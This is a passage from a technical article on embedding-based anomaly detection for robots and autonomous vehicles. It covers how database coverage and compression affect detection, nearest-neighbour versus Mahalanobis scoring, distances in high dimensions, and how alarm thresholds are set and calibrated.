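A new task can make familiar scenes dangerous. A second drone sitting on a landing pad is harmless to a drone flying past, but not to one about to land there. The text template that Sinha and colleagues used includes the robot's current task, so the same scene gets a different embedding for each task. An image encoder gives the scene the same embedding whatever the task. Engineers can keep a separate database for each task, but then each database covers fewer situations.

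### Coverage matters more than size

The amount of data needed depends on how much normal conditions vary. PatchCore, the factory-inspection method introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), matched the best previous detectors with only a fifth of the defect-free training images. A factory camera sees the same product from much the same angle every time. A car probably needs more data because its surroundings change constantly.

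Sinha and colleagues wrote the list of nominal concepts for their text-only scenarios themselves, so they could measure what share of those concepts a database covered. A concept is an object or a combination of objects, so "ice", "helipad" and "icy helipad" count as three. In one version of the experiment they filled the database with larger and larger random samples of nominal scenes, and in the other they increased the share of nominal concepts it covered. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of concepts covered, but only roughly logarithmically with the number of scenes, so later scenes added less than early ones.

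The two results are consistent because a random sample soon contains all the common concepts, and after that most new scenes are repeats. For the air taxi, a random 80% of the nominal scenes included almost every concept, and accuracy barely changed between such samples. The air taxi also depended most on coverage. Sinha and colleagues suggest that other nominal flying objects in the database, such as a blimp, help the detector tell a swarming flock of birds from a single flying bird.

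Suppose roadworks appear on one trip in 100. After 100 independent trips, there is still a 37% chance that the database contains no roadworks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and it takes about 300 trips to reduce that chance to 5%. Recording more frames per second on each trip doesn't help. It would be quicker to send the robot to roadworks deliberately. Engineers should therefore seek out rare but safe conditions, and judge a database by how many different situations it contains rather than by its hours of footage.

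Text descriptions also let engineers increase coverage without collecting more data. Sinha and colleagues recorded the objects detected during a real drone's nominal flights, wrote a description for every combination of up to four detections, and embedded the descriptions. Twenty distinct detections would yield 6,195 descriptions. However, the database then includes combinations the drone never encountered. If "truck" and "traffic light" are both on the list, a scene containing both counts as nominal. The detector can still flag an odd relation between objects if a single detection describes it, such as "a drone on the red box".

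Outside such experiments, nobody has a complete list of nominal concepts, so engineers cannot calculate what share of them a database covers. They can estimate this share by testing the detector on nominal data from places or days missing from the database.

### Routes missing from the database

Sinha and colleagues ran a test of this kind in CARLA. Their original database included the test routes, which represents a car meeting something strange on a road it often uses. For the new test, they removed every route on which an anomaly occurred from the database, so the car was driving on unfamiliar roads. Each cell gives the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the balanced accuracy.

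| Encoder | Routes in the database | Routes left out |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images) | 0.86 / 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.57 / 0.71 |
| Mistral (text) | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.19 / 0.89 |
| MPNet (text) | 0.69 / 0.05 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.11 / 0.72 |

Removing routes from the database raised CLIP's false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.57. At 10 frames a second, that is about 340 false alarms a minute, up from about 30. Its detection rate also rose, to 0.99, but only because it was flagging most frames. The false alarms probably increased because CLIP is sensitive to appearance, which makes ordinary buildings and trees on a new route look novel. The smaller database may also account for part of the increase.

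Sinha and colleagues' figures suggest that differences in appearance do affect the text route, although they concluded otherwise. Mistral's false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled, and MPNet raised twice as many false alarms while detecting fewer anomalies. Text was still much more robust than images, but these results presumably depend on corrected object lists, as the earlier ones did.

An image encoder's experience database therefore has to cover places as well as concepts. A warehouse robot or a shuttle bus can record each of its routes in different light and weather before anyone relies on the detector, but a car that may go anywhere can't record every road in advance. Its developers would need an encoder that is less sensitive to appearance, or would have to tolerate many false alarms on each new road.

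The test also shows how easily an evaluation can overstate a detector's performance. If engineers pick test frames at random from their drives, most will have a nearly identical frame in the database, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. Keeping whole routes out of the database and testing on those gives a better estimate of how the detector will perform somewhere new.

### Storage and search

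A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. Storing one vector of 768 numbers per frame, at four bytes per number, takes 36,000 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 111 MB, for each hour. Storing DINOv2's 256 patch vectors per frame, with 384 numbers each, takes 36,000 × 256 × 384 × 4 bytes, or about 14 GB. A thousand hours would take about 111 GB or 14 TB.

The simplest way to find the closest match is exact search, which compares the new embedding with every stored one. For an hour of whole-image vectors, this takes about 28 million multiplications per frame, which is little work for a modern processor. Sinha and colleagues found that comparing embeddings took negligible time next to computing them. On their drone's onboard computer, the object detector and the smaller text encoder together took about 53 milliseconds.

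Exact search also works for much larger databases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used the Faiss software library to search embeddings of about a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Processing one image took 10.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 for methods without a search, so the search took about 3.5 milliseconds.

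Patch vectors require far more computation. An hour of data contains 9.2 million of them, and each new frame has 256 patches to look up. The lookups take about 900 billion multiplications per frame, or 9 trillion a second at 10 frames a second, and the number grows with every hour of data added.

Approximate search reduces the work but carries a small risk of missing the closest match. One common method sorts the stored vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters nearest to the new vector. It may also replace each vector with a short code, which saves memory but makes the distances less precise. If the search misses the nearest neighbour, it returns one further away. This makes a familiar scene look more novel than it is, which can cause a false alarm but not a missed anomaly. Imprecise codes can cause either error.

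Roth and colleagues tested approximate search on images of factory products. It lowered PatchCore's AUROC from 0.991 to 0.980 and was slower than an exact search of a well-chosen 1% of the vectors. This suggests that engineers should try shrinking the database before they use approximate search.

### Compressing the database

The easiest data to discard are near-duplicates. A car that waits a minute at a red light records 600 almost identical frames. Before adding a new embedding, the software can compare it with the closest stored one and skip it if their similarity exceeds, say, 0.99. Skipping near-duplicates also helps with calibration, because having them in the database can make the threshold too strict.

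The worst effect of discarding these vectors can be calculated. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of c corresponds to a straight-line distance of √(2 − 2c), so a similarity of 0.99 is a distance of 0.14. If every discarded vector lies within 0.14 of one that remains, discarding them can increase the distance from a new observation to its nearest match by at most 0.14. The delivery drone described earlier raises an alarm when the best similarity falls below 0.90. A view whose best similarity was 0.96 before the discarding could drop to 0.91 at worst and still pass, but one at 0.95 could drop just below 0.90 and cause a false alarm.

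Greedy selection, which PatchCore uses, reduces the database to a chosen size. The aim is to pick a subset such that the largest distance from any original vector to its nearest selected one is as small as possible. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable for large databases, so the algorithm approximates it:

1. Start with one vector.
2. For each remaining vector, find the distance to the nearest one selected so far.
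3. Select the vector for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat until the subset reaches the chosen size.

Suppose the vectors are points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30, and the algorithm has to choose three, starting from 0. It adds 30, the furthest point, and then 11. Every discarded point is now within 2 of a selected one. A random choice of three points would leave out 30 half the time, and the detector would then treat a rare but normal situation as an anomaly. But greedy selection is also very likely to keep mistaken entries, since they tend to lie far from the rest.

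Measurements of how much accuracy is lost through compression come from outside robotics, and they vary. On factory products, Roth and colleagues recorded an AUROC of 0.991 with the full database and 0.990 with either 10% or 1% of it. The time per image fell from 0.6 seconds with the full database to 0.22 with 10% and 0.17 with 1%. The full database was highly redundant, with fewer than 30% of its vectors ever serving as a match during testing, compared with nearly 95% of those in the 1% subset. In surveillance video, *VideoPatchCore* (2024) found that AUROC differed by less than 0.005 between keeping 1% and keeping 99%. Compressing each video separately gave almost the same result as compressing all of them together. If this holds for robots, each robot in a fleet could compress its own recordings before sending them to a shared database.

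However, *That's BAD* (2023) reports that keeping 1% lowered AUROC from 0.973 to 0.905 in one setting and from 0.953 to 0.761 in another. Keeping 10% lowered it by at most 0.01. The task was harder because the stored images were unlabelled and included defective products, so a small subset also had to represent rare defects.

Another weakness of greedy selection is that it spreads its choices evenly, so the most common scenes get few entries relative to how often they occur, and an ordinary observation may have no very close match. *LIBAD* (2026) measured this on battery electrodes, keeping 5% of the vectors. At a threshold that caught 95% of defects, standard greedy selection raised false alarms on 60.4% of normal samples, and a version that favoured densely populated regions reduced this to 54.3%. The equivalent for a car would be to keep extra examples of the roads it uses every day.

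Standard greedy selection needs all the data at once, which is awkward for a robot that keeps recording. *Domain-independent detection of known anomalies* (2024) describes a version that processes one image at a time, adding the patches furthest from anything already stored. But it takes a fixed share of the patches from every image, even when the image contains nothing new, so a robot would still need to skip near-duplicates first.

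Clustering can also reduce the size of the database. *PaAno+* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a detector for sensor readings over time, groups similar embeddings with k-means and keeps the embedding closest to the centre of each group. This is safer than keeping the centre, which is an average and may not correspond to any situation that occurred. Reducing the database from 10% of its original size to 1% lowered performance by less than 1.5%. Because k-means minimises the total squared distance over all the data, it tends to represent common situations well but may merge a handful of rare ones into a larger group. Greedy selection has roughly the opposite bias.

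Even random selection can work when the data are plentiful and the score does not depend on a single neighbour. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of their ImageNet vectors and reduced k, the number of neighbours used for the score, from 1,000 to 10 to match. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, their detector missed 39.2% of unfamiliar images, compared with 38.5% for the full database. Engineers who compress a database need to adjust k similarly and then set the threshold again.

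It is unclear which of these results would apply to a robot. A robot's footage is more repetitive than a set of product photographs, which makes compression easier, but its surroundings are more varied, which makes losing a rare scene more likely. Keeping 1% of an hour's patch vectors would cut storage from 14 GB to about 142 MB and reduce the computation for an exact search by a factor of 100. Testing the compressed database on held-back routes would show how much the compression reduces detection accuracy.

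### Adding new experience

A database that never changes will keep causing the same false alarms. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, a drone's detector raised an alarm when the drone first saw a keyboard on the ground, and a language model classified the keyboard as harmless. They suggested, as future work, that a robot could learn from such classifications and avoid a second alarm for the same thing. The simplest way would be to add the keyboard's embedding to the database.

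The risk depends on who or what judges the anomaly. In a test on the air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 identified 89% of the dangerous anomalies when it reasoned step by step. If its classifications had gone straight into the database, the other 11% would have become examples of normal conditions. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but each mistake would have a lasting effect because the detector would no longer flag similar scenes for a second assessment.

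Correct verdicts can cause trouble too. Adding a vector can bring the nearest match closer but never push it further away, so with a fixed threshold, every addition makes the detector more permissive. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, a new entry makes everything within 26 degrees of it count as normal, not just the scene that someone judged. Suppose a scene 30 degrees from the database sets off an alarm, proves harmless and is added. The same then happens with a second scene 30 degrees further on, and a third 30 degrees beyond that. The database now contains an entry at 90 degrees to the original data, with a cosine similarity of 0. Each addition was reasonable, but together they make the detector accept everything in between, which nobody decided it should do.

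A score based on several neighbours slows this process down. If the score averages the five closest matches, one new entry with a similarity of 1.00 and four old ones with 0.78 give an average of 0.82, which would still trigger the drone's alarm. The robot would have to encounter the keyboard several times before the alarms stopped. It would pause unnecessarily a few times, but one wrong verdict would not be enough to stop the alarms.

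Engineers can also check each update before it takes effect. They can hold new entries for human review, record who approved each one, and test the enlarged database on a fixed set of anomalies that are never added to it. If the detection rate falls, they can find and delete the responsible entries without retraining the encoder. They should also look for entries to delete when the robot fails in a scene that the detector classified as familiar, since the closest stored match may not belong in the database.

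Zhu and colleagues keep their database at a fixed size by removing the oldest entries as new ones arrive, and they periodically recluster the rest. This suits sensor readings that drift slowly as a machine's environment changes. In an outdoor robot, the same rule could delete every entry from snowy streets by the end of summer, and the robot would then flag the next winter's first snowfall as unfamiliar even though it had handled those conditions well before.

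## Measuring distance from past experience

Once the database is ready, the detector has to reduce thousands of comparisons to a single novelty score. Neighbour scores use only the few stored embeddings closest to the new one. Gaussian scores summarise the whole database as a cloud with a centre and a shape, then measure how far the new embedding lies from the centre. Researchers have published results favouring each, and the better choice seems to depend largely on the features.

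### Scores from the nearest neighbours

Let e be the new embedding, and let e₍₁₎, e₍₂₎ and so on be the stored ones, ordered from closest to furthest. The delivery drone's score is then −cos(e, e₍₁₎). The top-k score averages over the k closest matches instead:

s(e) = −(1/k) [cos(e, e₍₁₎) + … + cos(e, e₍ₖ₎)]

Sun and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and use the straight-line distance to the k-th neighbour alone:

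rₖ(e) = ‖e − e₍ₖ₎‖

Cosine similarity and straight-line distance look like different choices, but for vectors of length 1 they put neighbours in the same order. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2cos(a, b)

The distance falls as the cosine rises, so any score that depends on a single neighbour ranks new observations identically under either measure. Averages over several neighbours can differ slightly because the distance formula includes a square root. For example, two matches with cosines of 1.00 and 0.90 have the same average cosine as two matches at 0.95, but the first pair's average distance is 0.22 and the second pair's is 0.32.

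Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the database holds unit vectors at angles of 0, 10, 20 and 25 degrees. A new observation arrives at 40 degrees. Its angles to the stored vectors, starting with the closest, are 15, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, with cosines of 0.966, 0.940, 0.866 and 0.766. The maximum-cosine score is −0.966. The top-3 score is −(0.966 + 0.940 + 0.866)/3, or −0.924. The distance to the third neighbour is √(2 − 2 × 0.866), or 0.518.

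A score based on several neighbours is less affected by a single wrong entry. Increasing the number of neighbours, k, reduces the effect further, but the database then needs at least k examples of every normal situation. If k is 5 and the database holds only three snowy scenes, at least two of the neighbours used to score a fourth snowy scene will be scenes without snow.

Sun and colleagues chose k by validation and ended up with 50 for a collection of 50,000 small photographs, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet. They found that the k-th distance and the average of the first k distances performed about equally well. They preferred the k-th distance because it has a clear interpretation as a measure of density. If a ball around e has to grow to radius rₖ before it contains k of the N stored vectors, the density of nominal data there is roughly

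k / (N · c · rₖᵐ⁻¹)

where m is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. (The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.) A threshold on rₖ is therefore a threshold on estimated density. They proved that this rule makes the same decisions as an optimal classifier using that estimate, provided unfamiliar observations are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region. Real anomalies are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

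### Scores from a fitted Gaussian

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the database with its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction:

d(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by the spread of the nominal data. If the standard deviation is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a deviation of 4 counts as 1 in the first direction and as 4 in the second. The score therefore rises only a little for changes that are common in nominal data and sharply for rare ones, whereas plain distance weights both equally. Computing the score also requires no search, so the amount of computation does not grow with the database.

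However, estimating Σ takes a lot of data. For embeddings of 768 numbers, Σ has about 295,000 distinct entries, and an estimate from 768 observations or fewer has no inverse. Engineers often add a small constant to the estimate's diagonal, which guarantees an inverse but does not supply the missing information.

A single Gaussian also has only one centre. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and half the stored values lie within 1 of −10 and the other half within 1 of +10. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10. A new observation at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 because it lies on the mean, even though the nearest stored value is about 9 away. The stored observations have distances of about 1, so the detector ranks all of them as more novel than the new one.

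An uneven split causes the opposite error. If 95% of the values lie around −10 and 5% around +10, the mean is −9 and the standard deviation is about 4.4. Values in the smaller group are more than four standard deviations from the mean, so the detector would probably flag them, even though the robot handled those situations well.

A Gaussian mixture avoids both errors by fitting several Gaussians, each with its own mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ, and scoring the squared distance to the nearest one:

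d(e) = minⱼ (e − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (e − μⱼ)

With one Gaussian per group, the observation at 0 is at least ten standard deviations from both centres.

Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, applied this score to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that moves bags of crisps from a trolley to a shelf in a replica supermarket. The robot runs on GR00T N1.6, a VLA with a separate encoder for the robot's own state. The training data consists of 81 demonstrations by a human operator, lasting 51.5 minutes in total and recorded 25 times a second. The team passed every time step through the state encoder and fitted a mixture to the resulting embeddings, about 77,000 in all. They chose a mixture because the task can be done in several valid ways, and a single Gaussian would flag some of them as anomalous. The tool also reports how unusual each joint's position is, which helps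 an engineer find the cause of a high score.

They used the tool to investigate a drop in performance. One round of further training, partly on the robot's own attempts, raised its success rate from 32% to 42%, but a second round reduced it to 22%. The mixture showed that the retrained robot was moving into states that were rare in the human demonstrations. This fits the team's explanation that the robot's own attempts had come to dominate the training data. But they did not measure how many failures the score would detect, and each success rate comes from only 50 attempts. The encoder also receives only the positions of the arms, hands and waist, so the score would not change if a customer stepped in front of the shelf.

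When engineers already know how the data are grouped, they can fit a separate Gaussian to each group. Seligmann and colleagues did this for VLAs that plan a sequence of actions at once. They computed a separate mean and covariance for each position in the sequence and used the largest resulting distance as the score. Pooling all the positions into one Gaussian did worse. On a task with a drawer, a measure that penalises late and false alarms rose from 0.19 to 0.24. The researchers suspect that actions further in the future are harder to predict and so require different features.

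### Results in favour of neighbours

The early evidence mostly favoured neighbour scores. In 2022, Sun and colleagues compared them with Mahalanobis distance on the features of image classifiers, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the kNN score missed 29.2% of unfamiliar images on average and Mahalanobis distance missed 37.9%. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five unfamiliar sets. It missed only 9.2% of pictures of house numbers, for example, compared with 28.0% for kNN. But it missed 83.5% of pictures of places, compared with 47.8% for kNN. A statistical test showed that the features within each class did not follow a Gaussian distribution, as Mahalanobis distance assumes, which may be why its results varied so much between sets.

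In 2024, Sinha and colleagues used four language encoders to compare top-k scores (with k set to 1, 3, 5 and 10) and Mahalanobis distance on their written air-taxi scenes. When the database covered all the nominal concepts, the scores differed in accuracy by at most about 5% for every encoder except OpenAI's Ada 002. With little data, top-1 and Mahalanobis distance did poorly for most encoders, though Mahalanobis distance worked better with MPNet than with the others. A small database probably hurts top-1 because the closest match depends largely on chance, and Mahalanobis distance because the covariance is hard to estimate. The team used top-5 for their main results.

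These comparisons used photographs and written scenes, not robots attempting tasks. In September 2026, O'Mahoney and Havoutis published a comparison based on the VLA π0.5. They recorded the robot's attempts at simulated robot-arm tasks from LIBERO and from LIBERO-plus, which adds disturbances such as new camera angles and lighting. They also recorded its attempts at the two real tasks described earlier, pulling off a pen lid and unplugging an Ethernet cable. The experience database held the observations from the VLA's training data. For each new observation, they computed the average distance to the ten nearest stored embeddings, then averaged these distances over the episode. For every method, this worked better than taking the maximum over the episode.

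They computed kNN distance on features from the VLA's image encoder and again on features taken after its language model. They also tested Mahalanobis distance and two methods that don't use a database. One was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns how likely different features are. The other had the VLA generate 16 action plans from the same observation and measured how much the plans varied. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure.

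| Method | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Pen lid | Ethernet | Mean per episode | Mean per time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, image features | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder, image features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis, image features | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Variation between plans | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
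| kNN, after the language model | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

On the same image features, kNN beat Mahalanobis distance in all four settings. Its small lead over the autoencoder could be chance, especially since each real task had only 50 recorded attempts. The choice of features mattered more than the choice of score. Using features from after the language model reduced kNN's mean from 0.82 to 0.57. On LIBERO, kNN fell to 0.31, which means failed episodes usually looked more familiar than successful ones.

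The per-time-step figures are lower partly because each frame is given the coarse label of its whole episode. But the per-episode figure of 0.82 is too optimistic for live detection, because it uses the complete recording, while a robot has to decide whether to stop before the episode ends.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis used familiarity as a training signal rather than an alarm. They rewarded the VLA for staying close to familiar observations and kept a large penalty for failure. Its success rate on the Ethernet task rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 72% when the reward depended only on success and time taken. On the pen lid task, where failures are hard to see, the two rewards led to similar success rates of 52% and 48%.

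### Results in favour of a Gaussian

Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a single Gaussian to internal features that a VLA computes just before it produces its actions, and used Mahalanobis distance as the score. On a real robot arm, the score separated 120 successful from 120 failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.912. They also placed an object out of reach, so that the arm would stretch until its built-in safety system stopped it. The safety system had to stop the arm in all 20 trials without the monitor, but in only 4 of 20 trials with it, because the robot paused first in the other 16.

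The results varied more in simulation. For the VLA π0, the AUROC was 0.98 on the LIBERO tasks that vary the object but only 0.56 on those that vary the layout, even on "seen" tasks, meaning those for which the detector had data. On ten longer tasks, the team compared three ways of scoring the same features: a single Gaussian, a Gaussian mixture and kNN. They repeated the test with a simpler input, the eight numbers that describe the robot's own position.

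| Input and score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VLA features, Gaussian | 0.709 | 0.641 |
| VLA features, mixture | 0.593 | 0.422 |
| VLA features, kNN | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| Robot position, Gaussian | 0.619 | 0.493 |
| Robot position, mixture | 0.654 | 0.514 |
| Robot position, kNN | 0.700 | 0.543 |

(The paper's main results list the Gaussian's 0.709 and 0.641 the other way round, so one set of columns is probably swapped. The Gaussian leads on the VLA features either way.)

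The mixture reached 0.959 on the episodes used to fit it but did worst on new ones. This is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. The supermarket robot's mixture might have the same weakness; Sala Sisó and colleagues did not report how well it separated new successes from new failures.

The disagreement with O'Mahoney and Havoutis most likely comes from the features. On the same tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that the Gaussian score worked best with the VLA's features, while kNN worked best with the robot's position. Image features may form a separate cluster for each scene and camera view, which suits kNN, while features close to the VLA's output may form a smoother cloud. Lyu and colleagues claim only that a Gaussian works, not that the cloud is truly Gaussian.

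The experiments also differed in how they scored episodes. Lyu and colleagues used the maximum score in each episode, so a single odd frame could decide the result, while O'Mahoney and Havoutis used the mean. The robots probably failed in different ways, since π0 succeeded 43% of the time on the ten longer tasks and π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time. Unseen tasks may also favour a Gaussian. No frame from a new task has a close match in the database, so kNN distances are large whether or not the robot is succeeding, but a Gaussian may still capture how features usually vary. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

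A third comparison suggests that neither score is better in general. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested both on features from the part of a VLA that produces actions. With the OpenVLA model, kNN had the higher balanced accuracy on seen tasks (0.758 to 0.670). With π0 on the same suite of tasks, Mahalanobis distance scored higher (0.788 to 0.580). With π0.5 on another suite, Mahalanobis distance scored higher on seen tasks (0.637 to 0.535) and kNN scored higher on unseen ones (0.704 to 0.611). On a real robot arm, the two were within 0.03 of each other in three of four tests. Both scores also used examples of failures, so the figures do not show how well the scores work with nominal data alone. But they do suggest that a Gaussian is not always the better choice for features from near the output.

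*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance, reporting that it was the most stable of the options tested. Seligmann and colleagues found that two learned scores did no better on average, although both required extra training. Engineers can compute a Gaussian score and a neighbour score from the same saved embeddings and compare them on held-back episodes, instead of relying on results from another robot.

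The choice of score cannot make up for unsuitable features. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested both scores on surveillance video. kNN had an AUROC of 0.707 and Mahalanobis distance 0.704 when the normal footage and the test footage came from the same dataset, but these fell to 0.505 and 0.497, about chance level, when the footage came from different datasets. The features mostly described what a particular place looked like, so neither score was useful for recognising normal behaviour somewhere else.

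### Distances in high dimensions

Both kinds of score are computed in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where distances behave differently than in the two-dimensional example. One effect is that distances become nearly equal, which mathematicians call concentration. The cosine between two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. For m = 768 that is 0.036, so almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular. Even the closest of 10,000 random vectors to a new one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it and a distance of 1.31, compared with 1.41 for an average vector.

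The density formula shows the same problem. Density depends on rₖ raised to the power m − 1, so halving the density in 768 dimensions increases rₖ by only 0.09%. But real embeddings are not spread evenly in every direction. If they vary in only about 20 directions, halving the density increases rₖ by about 3.5%, which is easier to detect. The number of directions in which the data really vary, called the intrinsic dimension, matters more than the length of the vector.

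The other effect is that some stored vectors become hubs, which are the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of other vectors. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software library for measuring the problem, reports that hubs become more common as the number of dimensions grows. "Antihubs", which are never another vector's nearest neighbour, also become more common.

*A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains hubs by their position near the mean of the data. If new observations scatter around a mean μ, their average squared distance to a stored vector y is V + ‖y − μ‖², where V is the same for every y. Vectors near the mean are therefore slightly closer to new observations on average. In high dimensions, other differences between distances are relatively small, so this one often determines which vector is closest. When data form several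 clusters, points near the centre of each cluster tend to become hubs, according to *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023). The explanation is not settled, because hubs should instead lie at the extremes of the data according to *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), a study of search algorithms.

A hub, meaning a stored vector that is the closest match for unusually many observations, harms a novelty detector only if it is misleadingly close to unfamiliar ones, because the detector uses only the distance. In a search engine, returning a hub in place of a better match is itself an error. A blurred or nearly blank image might be misleadingly close if its embedding lies between those of many different scenes. Engineers can look for hubs by counting how often each stored vector is the closest match for held-back data from normal operation, then inspecting the vectors with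 the highest counts.

The simplest remedy is normalisation, which means scaling every vector to length 1. Without it, length can matter more than direction. For example, a familiar observation of length 20 is 10 away from a stored vector of length 10 that points the same way. An unfamiliar observation of length 5, at an angle of 60 degrees to the stored vector, is only 8.7 away. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. Their detector missed about 99% of unfamiliar images without normalisation and 38% with it. Normalisation also prevents a short vector near the origin from becoming a hub, but vectors that point in the average direction are still more likely than others to become hubs. Subtracting the mean before normalising reduces this tendency.

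Engineers can also reduce the number of dimensions, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the nominal data vary most. This removes noise and speeds up the search. But an anomaly may differ from nominal data in the directions that PCA discards, which are the ones Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily. Park and colleagues tested a method that applies PCA and then measures the distance to the nearest of a few cluster centres. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 over ten tests, and it beat both kNN and Mahalanobis distance in only one. Replacing the database with a few centres may have caused some of this loss. The method is also harder to tune. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* tried 18 configurations of it, compared with six for kNN and two for Mahalanobis distance.

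A third remedy is to compare each distance with the local density of the database. The detector can divide the distance to the nearest stored vector by that vector's distance to its own neighbours. Suppose a new observation is 0.3 from a stored view of a busy road whose neighbours are 0.05 away. The ratio is 6, so the observation is unusual for that part of the database. If the observation is instead 0.3 from a stored snowy scene whose neighbours are also 0.3 away, the ratio is 1. A single threshold on plain distance would tend to flag rare conditions with few stored examples, and the ratio adjusts for this.

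The evidence for local density is mixed. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that rescaling distances works better than centring when matching images with text. But *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* tried local scaling on one collection of texts and dropped it because it reduced errors less often than other methods. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the local outlier factor, a local-density score, missed 40.1% of unfamiliar images, while plain kNN distance on the same features missed 11.1%. A local-density score allows larger distances in sparse regions of the database, whether those regions hold rare normal conditions or a few mistaken entries.

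## Setting the threshold for frames and whole episodes

Whichever score engineers choose, they have to decide how high it can go before the robot reacts. Because real anomalies are scarce, most set the threshold from nominal data alone, based on how many false alarms they can accept. This is straightforward for single, unrelated observations, but a robot's camera produces thousands of closely related frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate that sounds low for one frame can make the robot unusable.

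### A percentile of the stored scores

The simplest method sets the threshold using the experience database. Sinha and colleagues score each stored embedding as if it were new, then set the threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores, usually the 95th. They leave each embedding out of the database while scoring it. Otherwise every embedding would match itself, every score and therefore the threshold would be −1, and the detector would flag any observation that was not an exact copy of a stored one.

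The maximum-cosine score can be used to set a threshold for the four stored vectors from the earlier example, at 0, 10, 20 and 25 degrees. The vectors at 0 and 10 degrees are each 10 degrees from their nearest neighbour, so they score −0.985. Those at 20 and 25 degrees are 5 degrees apart and score −0.996. The threshold is the 95th percentile, which is the smallest value that at least 95% of the scores do not exceed. With only four scores, this is the highest one, −0.985, so the detector flags anything more than 10 degrees from its nearest stored vector. The new observation in that example scored −0.966, so it triggers an alarm.

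This method sets the threshold too low if the data come from video. Suppose the camera recorded each of the four situations as three frames, 0.1 degrees apart. Leaving out one frame still leaves an almost identical one from the same moment in the database. The threshold therefore shrinks from 10 degrees to 0.1, and the detector will flag nearly every frame on the next trip. Averaging over several neighbours doesn't help if the camera recorded dozens of similar frames.

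The remedy is to leave out everything recorded in the same sequence, as *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* does. In the example, this restores the threshold to 10 degrees. The data left out should be as unfamiliar as what the robot will encounter in use. If a car will drive on roads missing from its database, engineers should leave out whole routes, although this will loosen the threshold and let more anomalies through.

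The choice of percentile matters too. Sinha and colleagues varied it on their written air-taxi scenes, with 80% of the nominal scenes in the database, and measured the accuracy:

| Encoder | 75th percentile | 85th | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI Ada 002 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

They concluded that the detector was reasonably robust to the choice of threshold, which is fair with respect to accuracy. But a threshold at the 75th percentile flags about a quarter of nominal scenes and one at the 95th flags about a twentieth, a large difference for anyone who has to respond to the alarms. Ada 002 stopped improving at the 90th percentile, probably because raising the threshold further added about as many missed anomalies as it removed false alarms.

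For their real drone, the team recorded a few staged anomalies, such as objects placed on the landing box, and chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of them. This controls the detection rate for anomalies like the staged ones, but not the false-alarm rate.

### A bound on the false-alarm rate

A percentile of past scores only estimates how often future nominal scores will exceed the threshold, and the estimate can be poor when there are few scores. Conformal prediction makes a small correction that turns the estimate into a bound. In its simplest version, split conformal prediction, engineers keep a calibration set of n nominal observations out of the database and score each one against the database.

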